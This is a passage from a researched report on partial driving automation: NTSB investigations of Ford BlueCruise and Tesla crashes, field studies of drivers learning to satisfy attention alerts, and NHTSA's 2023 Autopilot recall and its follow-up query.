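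The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a work zone, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. At 3:16 a.m., the Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. The monitoring system recorded the Ford driver's eyes as on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, but an image taken two seconds before impact showed her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

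The camera faced the driver from below, so it could not see an object held just above the wheel. A phone there is almost in line with the driver's view of the road. The NTSB tested this in a parked Mach-E with a stand-in for the driver. He looked at a phone held upright and then sideways, and both times the system recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, the system correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments. The test shows that a driver could use a phone this way without a warning. Investigators could not examine the crash driver's phone, so they called phone use "likely".

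### Alcohol and phones

The NTSB estimated that the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired. Her blood also contained the active compound in cannabis. The NTSB cited this impairment in its probable cause, along with distraction and overreliance on and misuse of the automation.

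A drunk driver at that speed might have hit the Elantra in any car, so this crash is weaker evidence than the San Antonio crash that automation erodes attention. Investigators also never learned how well the driver knew BlueCruise. But the crash does show a limit of the monitoring system, which classified her as attentive with high confidence while she was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone. Ford had not designed the system to detect impairment.

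In the San Antonio crash, the driver of the stopped Honda had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped there. Police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver.

Phones account for only some of the distraction, so banning them would not eliminate it. The Mountain View driver was playing a game on a phone, but the San Antonio driver was looking at the car's built-in screen for directions. At Williston, investigators found no evidence that the driver was using any device, though damage left the results for his phone inconclusive.

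### What Ford let drivers switch off

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver hasn't reacted. In the Mach-E it was switched on by default each time the car started, but the driver could turn it off and keep using BlueCruise. The NTSB called this a safety risk. Neither driver had turned it off, but it didn't apply the brakes in either crash.

The Philadelphia car's data suggest why. The system gave each detection a confidence score from 0 to 5 and braked only at 5. It first registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a score of 0. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to recognise a stationary vehicle with enough certainty at night and at high speed, and that its balance between missed hazards and false alarms was consistent with the rest of the industry. The NTSB accepted that the situations in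 both crashes were probably beyond what the technology could handle.

Ford's explanation is a reasonable defence of the brakes, but it also supports the case against BlueCruise. If emergency braking can't be expected to work when a car approaches a stopped one at 75 mph in the dark, avoiding a crash depends entirely on the driver's attention. Ford nevertheless allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, and hands-on driving with BlueCruise at up to 113 mph.

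Ford also offered a form of cruise control that read speed limits and adjusted to them, but BlueCruise did not require it. Drivers could set it as much as 20 mph over the limit. The Philadelphia car was 27 mph over, so the NTSB inferred that the feature was off. Even with it on, the driver could have gone 65 mph in the 45 mph zone. Given the road layout, she would have had nearly eight seconds to see the Elantra at 45 mph, compared with about five at the speed she was travelling.

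A federal rule that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 should help by requiring them to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph and to start braking for one at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB considered a car travelling at 74 mph that begins braking at the distance a car at 62 mph would need to stop. It would still hit the stopped vehicle, but at about 39 mph. Based on one study's figures, the lower speed would reduce the chance of serious or fatal injury from 76% to less than 1%.

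### What recurred over ten years

In all six crashes, the car failed to react to something in its path and did not warn the driver in time to act. Four of the objects were stationary, and two were trucks crossing from the side. The makers knew about this weakness, and it is why the driver has to supervise the system.

The NTSB also found overreliance on the automation every time. Overreliance is harder to prove than speed or braking force because investigators usually infer it from a driver's failure to respond to a hazard that an attentive person would have seen, and people in ordinary cars miss hazards too. The best evidence is behaviour that would be almost impossible without automation. The Williston driver, for example, kept the car in its lane for nearly six minutes without touching the wheel.

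Ignorance of the system does not explain the pattern well. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and had driven it for almost 12,000 miles, and the Mountain View driver knew exactly where his car made mistakes. The NTSB concluded that instructions and warnings have limited effect, and that makers should design the automation itself to keep drivers involved. One method is to let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the system off. (Experiments on attention, which help explain why experienced drivers stop watching, come in the next section.)

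Use outside the operating domain was a clear factor in only two of the six crashes, Williston and Delray Beach. The others happened on motorways, where the makers intended their systems to work. Ford's map would have blocked hands-free mode on the two Florida roads, but it didn't exclude a work zone with a lower speed limit and still listed the old limit of 55 mph there.

None of these crashes happened during a lane change that the car made without the driver's approval. The Fords ran BlueCruise 1.0, in which the driver made every lane change, and Tesla did not let owners switch off the lane-change confirmation until a month after the Delray Beach crash. The crashes are therefore strong evidence about what happens when people stop watching, but only indirect evidence about removing a request for consent. A confirmation prompt would not have helped in San Antonio, where the car crashed while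 continuing in its lane.

The other recurring problem was getting data from the cars. At Williston, investigators needed Tesla's software to read the car's records. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power as the reason, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards. In Philadelphia, the same type of module saved only the last two seconds before impact, too little to show when another car had swerved out of the Ford's path. The police needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was on.

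Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes involving partial automation, but they can report only the ones they know about. By the end of 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of many crashes, so the totals partly reflect how well each carmaker tracks crashes and are not a reliable safety ranking.

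### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB keeps each recommendation open until it is satisfied with the response, stops pursuing the recommendation, or replaces it. The table lists the main recommendations and their status as of March 2026, unless another date is shown.

| Year | Addressed to | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Tesla and five other carmakers | Stop the system working in conditions it was not designed for | Five had replied by 2020; Tesla had not |
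| 2017 | The same six | Find a better test of attention than force on the wheel | Acceptable response from five, unacceptable from one |
| 2017 | Transportation Department and NHTSA | Define the crash data needed on automation, and make cars record it | No rule; the NTSB closed both requests as unacceptable and issued a new one |
| 2017 | NHTSA | Make carmakers report crashes and miles driven with automation on | Partly met by the 2021 reporting order; closed as unacceptable |
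| 2020 | NHTSA | Check Tesla's Autopilot for safety defects | Open, with an acceptable response |
| 2020 | NHTSA | Set standards for driver monitoring and require it | Research but no standard; closed as acceptable and replaced |
| 2020 | SAE International | Help write those standards | No response |
| 2022 | NHTSA | Require new cars to detect drunk drivers and limit their driving | No rule; the NTSB repeated the request |

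The NTSB found only one carmaker's response on driver attention unacceptable and did not name the company, which was probably Tesla. In October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Musk that Tesla had still not answered the NTSB's 2017 recommendations. Tesla later switched to a cabin camera, which came closer to what the NTSB wanted.

Tesla told NTSB staff that operating-domain limits do not apply to partial automation, because the driver decides where the system is suitable. SAE International's definitions support this. But the driver at Delray Beach judged the system suitable for the same kind of road where the first death, at Williston, had shown the danger three years earlier.

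The US government's record is no better. NHTSA missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for a rule on technology to prevent drunk driving. It also planned to consider requiring cars to record data on partial automation, but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union already requires new cars to record what their safety systems were doing before a crash.

In 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and can distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. It also asked for cars to record automation data and notify their manufacturer of serious crashes. It asked the Transportation Department for design guidelines that include maximum speeds. It asked Ford for better monitoring, emergency braking that stays on while BlueCruise is in use, and tighter limits on speeding.

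Both of the NTSB's requests to Ford cover only new vehicles. Ford can also update software in cars it has already sold. The timer that a 0.2-second glance resets seems suited to such an update, but the NTSB did not ask for one. Owners of existing cars will get a stricter timer only if Ford chooses to send it or a regulator orders it.

The 2017 request for data on miles driven would have addressed the main weakness of the NTSB's method, which is that it examines crashes without comparing them with the trips on which supervision worked. NHTSA's reporting order requires companies to report crashes but not the miles driven with the system on. Carmakers hold much of the mileage data, and without it nobody outside the companies can make that comparison.

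## Why do drivers lose track of the mode and stop watching?

A crash investigation covers a single trip, so researchers have filmed drivers for weeks at a time to learn how people come to stop supervising. Psychologists studied similar problems in cockpits and control rooms decades earlier. Their work points to two separate failures: mode confusion, in which the driver believes the car is steering when it isn't, and lapsed watching, in which the driver knows the car is steering but has stopped checking whether it steers well. A clearer display might fix mode confusion without helping a driver who has stopped watching.

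### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Pilots lost track of automation modes before drivers did. Sarter, in *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, dates the first reports of this from modern airliners to the late 1980s. The main causes included poor feedback from the automation and pilots' incomplete understanding of it. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, connects mode problems with four airline accidents. It traces these problems to difficulty in telling which mode is active, understanding how that mode behaves, and predicting what comes next.

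In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods asked 20 airline pilots to fly an hour-long scenario in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen knew the aircraft well, and six had nearly finished training on it. Just before take-off, each pilot had to explain how to abort the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, drives the throttles towards take-off power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Above 64 knots, they stay where the pilot puts them.

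Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection. Of the four who included it straight away, one thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

Later in the flight, an observer cut the simulated signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display where the indications had disappeared. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to alert pilots to a problem.

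They also explained why this kind of error was growing. Early machines changed mode only when somebody operated a control. Newer automation also changes mode by itself, for instance on reaching a preset altitude, so people can now get the mode wrong without having done anything. The same input can also have different effects at different moments. Before an airliner crashed at Bangalore in 1990, a pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. In that state, the selection triggered a descent with the engines at idle, which the crew discovered ten seconds before impact.

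Airline pilots have formal training and a second pilot beside them, while a car owner may have only a manual. Drivers can lose track of even a single function that is either on or off. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Shaikh and Krishnan, 2013) cites earlier research in which up to a third of drivers had at some point forgotten whether adaptive cruise control was on.

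### A nudge that turns off the steering

Tesla's Autopilot provides the clearest case on the road, because a driver can lose Autosteer while keeping cruise control:

1. The driver has both functions on.
2. The driver turns the wheel, perhaps without meaning to, hard enough to pass a set threshold.
3. Autosteer switches off, but cruise control stays on.
4. The car holds its speed, and nobody steers until the driver notices.

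NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) counts 111 crashes of this kind among the 956 the agency reviewed. The agency studied 55 of the 111 in detail, and 43 of those happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer.

A rough calculation shows why drivers had so little time. A car 1.85 metres wide in the centre of a typical US motorway lane has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side. At 70 mph it covers 31.3 metres a second. If it points one degree away from the lane, it drifts sideways at 31.3 × sin 1°, or 0.55 metres a second, and reaches the line in about 1.7 seconds. At two degrees it takes 0.8 seconds. On a bend with a radius of one kilometre, a car that keeps going straight reaches the line in about 1.4 seconds.

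These crashes were frequent but mostly mild. NHTSA recorded no deaths in any of the 111, and one injury in the 55 it examined closely. They are also imperfect evidence of mode confusion, because a car's logs don't record what the driver believed. NHTSA wrote only that drivers "may have inadvertently or unknowingly deactivated Autosteer". It considered the key contributor to be drivers' disengagement combined with the system's design. Some of these drivers may have had no belief about the mode because they were thinking about something else. Mode confusion and inattention make each other worse here, since an attentive driver would see the car start to drift and correct it.

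Autopilot also used force on the steering wheel for two different purposes. To check that the driver was there, the car displayed a message asking for a slight turning force on the wheel. A small force satisfied the check, but a larger one switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA doesn't report how many of the 111 overrides began as responses to this message, so this is only a possible cause. But drivers who are asked to push the wheel many times a day could easily push too hard and switch off the steering by accident.

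Other carmakers had solved the problem differently. In the rival systems that NHTSA tested, lane centring paused when the driver steered and then came back without further action. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA said could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. In a rival car, a driver who briefly steered and then relaxed would usually be right to assume that the car was steering again. (The next section covers Tesla's remedy, a setting that lets one pull of the stalk start both functions.)

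### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

Mode confusion requires a change that the driver misses, but drivers can stop watching even when the system does exactly what they expect for hours. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on wartime and post-war studies of vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She added that operators would not monitor a system effectively if it had worked acceptably for a long time.

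Engineers automate a job because the machine does it better, but then ask a person to check the machine. A driver in that role also loses practice at steering and braking, which are physical skills that fade with disuse, yet the moments when the driver has to take over tend to be harder than average. Bainbridge described control-room operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone has only a second or two.

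When automation improves, drivers may therefore cancel some of the benefit by watching less closely. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and its driver misses one mistake in 100. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. An update cuts the car's mistakes to one every 1,000 miles. If the driver relaxes and now misses one in ten, one mistake still goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles, and the whole benefit is lost. If the driver misses one in 20, one goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles, so a tenfold improvement in the car has made driving only twice as safe. These numbers are invented, and a carmaker could fairly reply that the second case is still an improvement. But they show why a carmaker can't work out the benefit of an update from the car's error rate alone.

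The half-hour limit applies only loosely to cars, because a driver on a motorway has more to look at than someone watching a steady gauge, and many trips are short. Boredom can't explain the Delray Beach crash, because the driver had only just switched Autopilot on. Habits that build up over weeks probably matter as much as fatigue within one trip.

NHTSA's crash data show how inattentive drivers can become. For 109 of the crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, the agency could determine how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these crashes, and at least ten seconds before in 19. In a partly overlapping set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the collision.

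### What changes over a month

Field studies can record these habits as they form. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent volunteers cars with interior cameras for about a month. In the first study, ten people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires hands on the wheel.

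IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) announced the results, which the researchers later corrected after finding errors in their video coding. In the corrected results, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

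Those multiples are less certain than they sound. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed an updated version of the same data alongside two new groups. There, the 17-fold difference is between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the second fortnight, and the increase from the first fortnight to the second is nearly tenfold. In absolute terms, hands-off driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time. The ten drivers together used Pilot Assist on motorways for about an hour in the second fortnight, so 6.2% is less than four minutes. The threefold rise in distraction fell just short of statistical significance, and the data are compatible with anything from no change to an elevenfold increase.

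The 29 drivers in the 2024 study fall into three groups because Volvo's dealers updated the cars' software twice during the research. "Distracted" in the table means doing something that takes hands and eyes, such as using a phone, eating or adjusting the car's controls. Each pair of figures gives the first fortnight, then the second.

| Group | Software | Hours with Pilot Assist | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Distracted in manual driving |
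|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | Before both updates | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | After the first update | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | After both updates | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |

In groups A and B, people new to Pilot Assist were at first less distracted with it than without it. They seem to have been wary of a car that steered itself, but only for the first few weeks. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. By the second fortnight, all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, though the gap for group C was by then small enough to be due to chance.

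The groups were distracted in different ways. Group A handled phones more and let go of the wheel. Group B almost never let go, but spent 24% of its Pilot Assist time in the second fortnight on things like eating and grooming, up from about 1%. A safeguard that monitors only hands or only phone use would have missed much of this distraction.

Some evidence suggests that partial automation doesn't make drivers less attentive. Reagan and colleagues describe a study by McDonnell and colleagues, who tested drivers before and after six weeks of using it. After six weeks, the drivers had a higher mental workload with the system on than when driving manually, which is hard to square with the idea that they had stopped paying attention. InsideEVs reported an IIHS test in which an SUV with a large pink teddy bear fixed to its rear repeatedly passed people driving a Mercedes. The site presented the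 test as a sign that such systems may make drivers more attentive. That is plausible for people who use the spare capacity to look around. But remembering a strange sight is different from being ready to brake, and many drivers in the Volvo footage seem to use the spare capacity to eat.

### Learning the timer

Carmakers' main answer to inattention is an alert that grows more insistent until the driver responds. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, examined what people learn from it. Fourteen volunteers who had never used partial automation drove 2020 Tesla Model 3s for a month, including 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. At that time the car checked attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel, and it escalated as follows:

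1. A small grey icon of hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen with a flashing blue light and a written request to turn the wheel slightly. There was no sound.
2. If the driver didn't respond, usually within 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car sounded a tone.
3. Two tones followed.
4. The tone became continuous, and the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip.

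The drivers triggered 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles, and 98% ended at the first stage. Mueller and colleagues found that the pattern changed quickly.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

First-stage alerts became 26% more frequent, while escalated alerts became 64% less frequent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the alerts escalated. After an alert ended, drivers who let go of the wheel again did so about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1. Around first-stage alerts, drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving.

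The check measured attention badly. In about half of the first-stage alerts, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to register. Drivers silenced 126 alerts with a knee or another part of the body. The request also drew drivers' eyes to the central screen, where it appeared. They looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage alert and 56% during it.

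David Harkey, the president of IIHS, drew the lesson in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Drivers whom the car has taught that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", he said, will do exactly that. Bainbridge had noticed something similar in factories. Managers made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them alert, and found that people can copy a number without noticing what it is. (Frequent permission prompts from AI agents raise the same worry under the name of approval fatigue.)

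### Does monitoring help?

The same data also provide the best argument for monitoring. Escalations fell by almost two-thirds, and lockouts dropped from nine in the first week to four, two and then one, so the alerts had some effect. Drivers plainly disliked the later stages of the alerts and changed their behaviour to avoid them. Long lapses became rarer, and these are the most dangerous because the longer a driver looks away, the more likely something is to appear in the road unseen.

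Lockouts also went to the drivers who most needed them. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, three others had the remaining four, and ten drivers had none. Such a penalty can restrain the few who misuse the system while barely affecting most drivers. The driver with 12 lockouts responded faster as the weeks passed. Three of the four drivers who were locked out later tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, and two of them did so within two seconds at least once. Slowing the car without locking them out might not have changed their behavior.

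But these gains are in the behavior the system measures. A driver who replaces one 30-second lapse with ten three-second lapses triggers fewer alarms but looks away for just as long. Whether that is safer depends on how much the driver notices between lapses, which the study didn't measure. It examined the 10 seconds before and after each alert, so it can't show how attentive drivers were over a whole trip. IIHS said the effect on safety is hard to measure.

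NHTSA's review found that drivers in the worst cases, the frontal crashes, had met the Tesla attention requirements in force before the December 2023 recall and still failed to react. Meeting those requirements evidently did not ensure that a driver would see a stopped vehicle.

Cameras that track drivers' eyes avoid warning attentive drivers for holding the wheel too lightly. But drivers can still learn how little they need to do to prevent a warning. Ford's camera, for example, restarted its timer after a glance at the road of only a fifth of a second. How the car responds to what it measures matters as much as the sensor. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli observe that driver monitoring is only as effective as the safeguards it supports.

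Mueller and colleagues propose making the timer harder for drivers to learn. A car could track how many alerts a driver has triggered on a trip, how far they escalated and what the driver did afterwards, and then respond sooner to someone whose attention keeps drifting. The researchers also suspect that alerts that begin earlier and escalate faster would leave less time for other activities, but say this needs testing. However, attentive drivers would get more false alarms if the sensor stayed as crude as the one in the 2020 cars, and they might then stop using the system or try to defeat it.

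In 2024 IIHS began rating how well partial automation systems keep drivers involved. Nearly all of the 14 systems in the first round were rated "poor", according to Motor1's *IIHS* report. The criteria favor systems that monitor both the driver's eyes and hands, escalate warnings quickly and let the driver steer without switching off. They also require the driver to start or confirm every automatic lane change, a form of consent that Tesla, GM and Ford had made optional or removed. The ratings are based on what researchers believe works and don't show that cars with poor ratings crash more often.

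### What an update does to a driver's expectations

An update can leave an owner with an outdated idea of the car's modes. It may also make failures so much rarer that the owner no longer gets regular reminders to pay attention.

Volvo's two updates show how little a driver may be told. The dealer's paperwork for the research cars confirmed each update but gave little detail about what had changed. After the first update, in June 2017, a researcher had to drive a car to find out. The steering now stayed on in places where it used to drop out, such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane markings. The second update, in July 2018, made the request to hold the wheel more urgent by adding a red icon and pulsing tones. Volvo also told the researchers in 2023 that the updates let a driver steer harder before lane centring became inactive. This made the system less sensitive to the driver's steering,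 whereas high sensitivity contributed to the Autosteer crashes.

An owner who had driven the old version for a year would have been used to taking the wheel at certain exits. Each takeover was a nuisance, but it was also a little practice at supervising the car. The update removed many of these takeovers, which would have made the car better to drive but left the owner less practiced at noticing when it had stopped steering.

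Each of the three groups of Volvo drivers had different software, and group C, which had the newest version, was by far the most distracted. This isn't a clean test of the idea, because the researchers had also changed how they chose and trained people. Group C drove more on motorways, and its training stressed the system's benefits, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. Reagan said of the differences between the groups that "we couldn't say for sure they were related to the software changes". The length of the hands-off spells does fit the second update. Group C's spells lasted about four seconds on average, against 11 seconds for group A in its second fortnight, and Volvo regards shorter spells as the expected effect of the stronger warnings.

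None of the drivers had learned one version and then received another, so the study can't show what happens to an owner whose car changes overnight. The cars in the Tesla study ran 12 software versions during the research, but Mueller and colleagues did not examine what difference the versions made.

Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people keep track of complex situations, drove a Tesla Model S for six months and published an account of her experience in 2017. She reported mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, a tendency to become distracted, and trouble forming an accurate picture of what the car could do. This is only one driver's account, but she made these errors despite having spent her career studying them.

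Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 people who used Autopilot, most of whom also had Full Self-Driving Beta. Some described trying each new release briefly to find its limits. Others stopped using the software for a while after an update because of bugs. Some also stopped temporarily after sudden braking for no visible reason, which Nordhoff and De Winter associate with Tesla's move from radar to cameras alone. Many switched the system off before a situation they expected it to handle badly. These drivers were supervising actively and adjusting their trust, as drivers must if gradual release is to be safe.

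These owners were not typical, however. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited them from online Tesla communities; 91% were men, and 30% worked as engineers. People who join a forum to discuss release notes are the most likely to read them. Even in this group, some said the system sometimes switched itself off for reasons they couldn't work out.

Informal testing also misses rare faults, though it finds common ones. Suppose a new version makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average. An owner who tries it carefully for 50 miles has about a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The owner then relaxes, having learned almost nothing about that mistake. As versions improve, this sort of test becomes less informative but leaves the owner just as confident.

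Carmakers could measure the effect directly. They already send new versions to some owners weeks before others, and many of their cars have a camera pointed at the driver. A company could choose at random which owners receive an update first, then compare how often the two groups look away, respond late or switch off the steering by accident. It could also ask a sample of owners what the new version does in specific situations, to see whether they understood the change. The comparison would need weeks of data, because the first two Volvo groups were most careful when the system was new to them.

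## Did recalls delivered as updates fix the problem?

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to stop drivers from misusing it. Tesla delivered the remedy as an over-the-air update, so owners did not have to take their cars anywhere.

A recall is a legal step as well as a repair. The manufacturer tells NHTSA that its product has a safety defect, offers a free remedy and reports each quarter how many vehicles have received it. Before a recall, NHTSA often conducts a preliminary evaluation and then a deeper engineering analysis. If it later doubts the remedy, it can open a recall query. Software updates have made remedies quick to deliver. Some remedies stop the car from making a dangerous manoeuvre, while others leave the car's driving unchanged and prompt the driver more strongly to supervise it.

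### What NHTSA found wrong with Autopilot

NHTSA began investigating on 13 August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot crashed where emergency crews were working. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because another vehicle was at fault, there was too little data or Autopilot was not fully on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211 crashes, which caused all 14 deaths, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or at least brake for. In 145, the car left a wet or slippery road. In 111, the driver seems to have switched off Autopilot's steering by accident, as the previous section described.

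Few of the frontal crashes happened too suddenly for a driver to react. Among the 109 for which NHTSA could tell how long the hazard had been visible, the time was less than two seconds in only eight. In July 2023 a Model Y hit a lorry turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, much as the Model S had at Williston seven years earlier. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

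NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for what the system allowed. Autopilot was easy to switch on, steered assertively and worked on many kinds of road, all of which gave drivers confidence in it. Light checks might be enough for a system that keeps the driver busy, and a more capable system might be reasonable with strict checks. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining permissive capabilities with weak checks. It also criticised the name Autopilot, because rivals preferred words such as "assist", which imply that the driver still has work to do.

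NHTSA wrote that this mismatch led to "foreseeable misuse", meaning use that violates the instructions but that the maker could have expected and designed the car to prevent. Tesla told drivers in its manuals to stay attentive, but NHTSA treated their predictable failure to do so as a defect in the car.

The investigation did not establish that drivers crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Tesla mainly receives automatic reports of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. Most other carmakers learn of crashes from customers' claims. NHTSA therefore relied on evidence of how the crashes happened, and it had no comparison group to show how often people driving without Autopilot also miss something in plain view.

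### Five changes, all aimed at the driver

Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but it filed a recall after two months of meetings. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, covers every version of Autosteer before the one with the remedy. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes the remedy's five parts.

| Problem | What the update changed |
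|---|---|
| Drivers switch off the steering without realising | Added an option to start cruise control and Autosteer with a single pull of the stalk; steering by hand then cancels both, and the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers can use Autopilot away from motorways | Made attention checks stricter near traffic lights and signs on such roads |
| Drivers stop watching as soon as Autopilot is on | Increased monitoring in the moments after activation |
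| Drivers stop watching later | Suspended Autopilot for a week after the car had forced it off three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera was available |
| Alerts are small and easy to miss | Enlarged the text and moved it higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

All five parts act on the driver. Except during the temporary suspensions, the car kept all its authority and could still steer on the same roads at the same speeds. The clearest example is the change for roads other than motorways. The NTSB had asked Tesla in 2017 to stop the system working in conditions it was not designed for, but the remedy let it keep working there under closer supervision. The stricter checks depend on traffic controls, so they may do nothing where a lorry turns across a highway that has no traffic lights.

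The extra monitoring after activation addresses the problem more directly. It might at least have given an early warning to the driver in the Delray Beach crash, who had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds before impact.

The recall distributed the software very effectively. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 90% of the cars had the update by the end of March 2024 and almost 99% by the end of 2025. Recalls that require a garage visit rarely reach so many cars. But a car counts as remedied once it has the new software, even if its owner has never turned on the single-pull option.

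### Twenty crashes after the update

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a query into the remedy the same day. It already had reports of 20 crashes in cars with the update, none with a reported injury (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the update installed |
|---|---|---|
| Hit something ahead | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
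| Left a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The mix of crashes is almost identical, although the recall was supposed to reduce mode confusion in particular. With only 20 crashes, the similarity could easily be chance.

From August 2022 to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these three types, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall amount to between four and five a month, which could be read in Tesla's favour. However, the later count was preliminary, many cars did not have the update for the whole period, and some reports may have arrived late. Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla over handling of Autopilot and FSD* describes an audit that the agency opened after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened.

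NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each week with Autopilot on, with and without the update. Those figures would settle whether the update had fixed the problem. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent and whether it had tested the changes on people.

NHTSA's engineers ran tests with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. That is a gap in the fix, because a driver can block the camera, and some of the recalled cars may not have one. But the tests don't show whether warnings came sooner after the update when the camera had a clear view.

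The single-pull option drew the most pointed questions. On cars already sold, it stayed off until the owner turned it on in a menu, and drivers could change the setting while driving. A driver who doesn't know that the steering can switch off separately has no reason to look for a setting that prevents it. But suddenly changing how the stalk worked for everyone would have created new mode confusion, since owners used to pulling once for cruise control would have got automatic steering as well. Tesla could have avoided that by leaving the stalk alone and making any steering by hand cancel both functions, but then the car would slow down every time a driver steered around a pothole.

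NHTSA also questioned whether the remedy would last. Tesla had already altered the sensitivity and timing of the extra monitoring after activation. Unlike a replacement brake part, a software remedy can change with each new release, and the owner may never notice.

Some of Tesla's most useful changes may have been outside the recall. Tesla sent separate updates to reduce crashes caused by skidding on water and collisions in high-speed turn lanes. NHTSA had already raised both problems with the company. An update that helps a car stay on a wet road could well prevent more crashes than larger warning text. But outside a recall, a carmaker doesn't have to call the fault a defect or report how many cars have the fix. NHTSA asked Tesla why it had left these updates out of the recall.

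Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who has advised NHTSA, doubted that better monitoring could solve the problem. Drivers can keep their eyes on the road while their minds are elsewhere, she told Fortune (2024), and monitoring technology is "still not going to force you to pay attention". This is a good argument against treating a warning as a full repair, but it goes a little too far as an argument against the recall, because lockouts made long lapses rarer among the drivers Mueller and colleagues studied.

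NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision on the query. As of December 2026 it is probably still open, more than two and a half years after it began and three years after the recall.

### Recalls of features that updates had added

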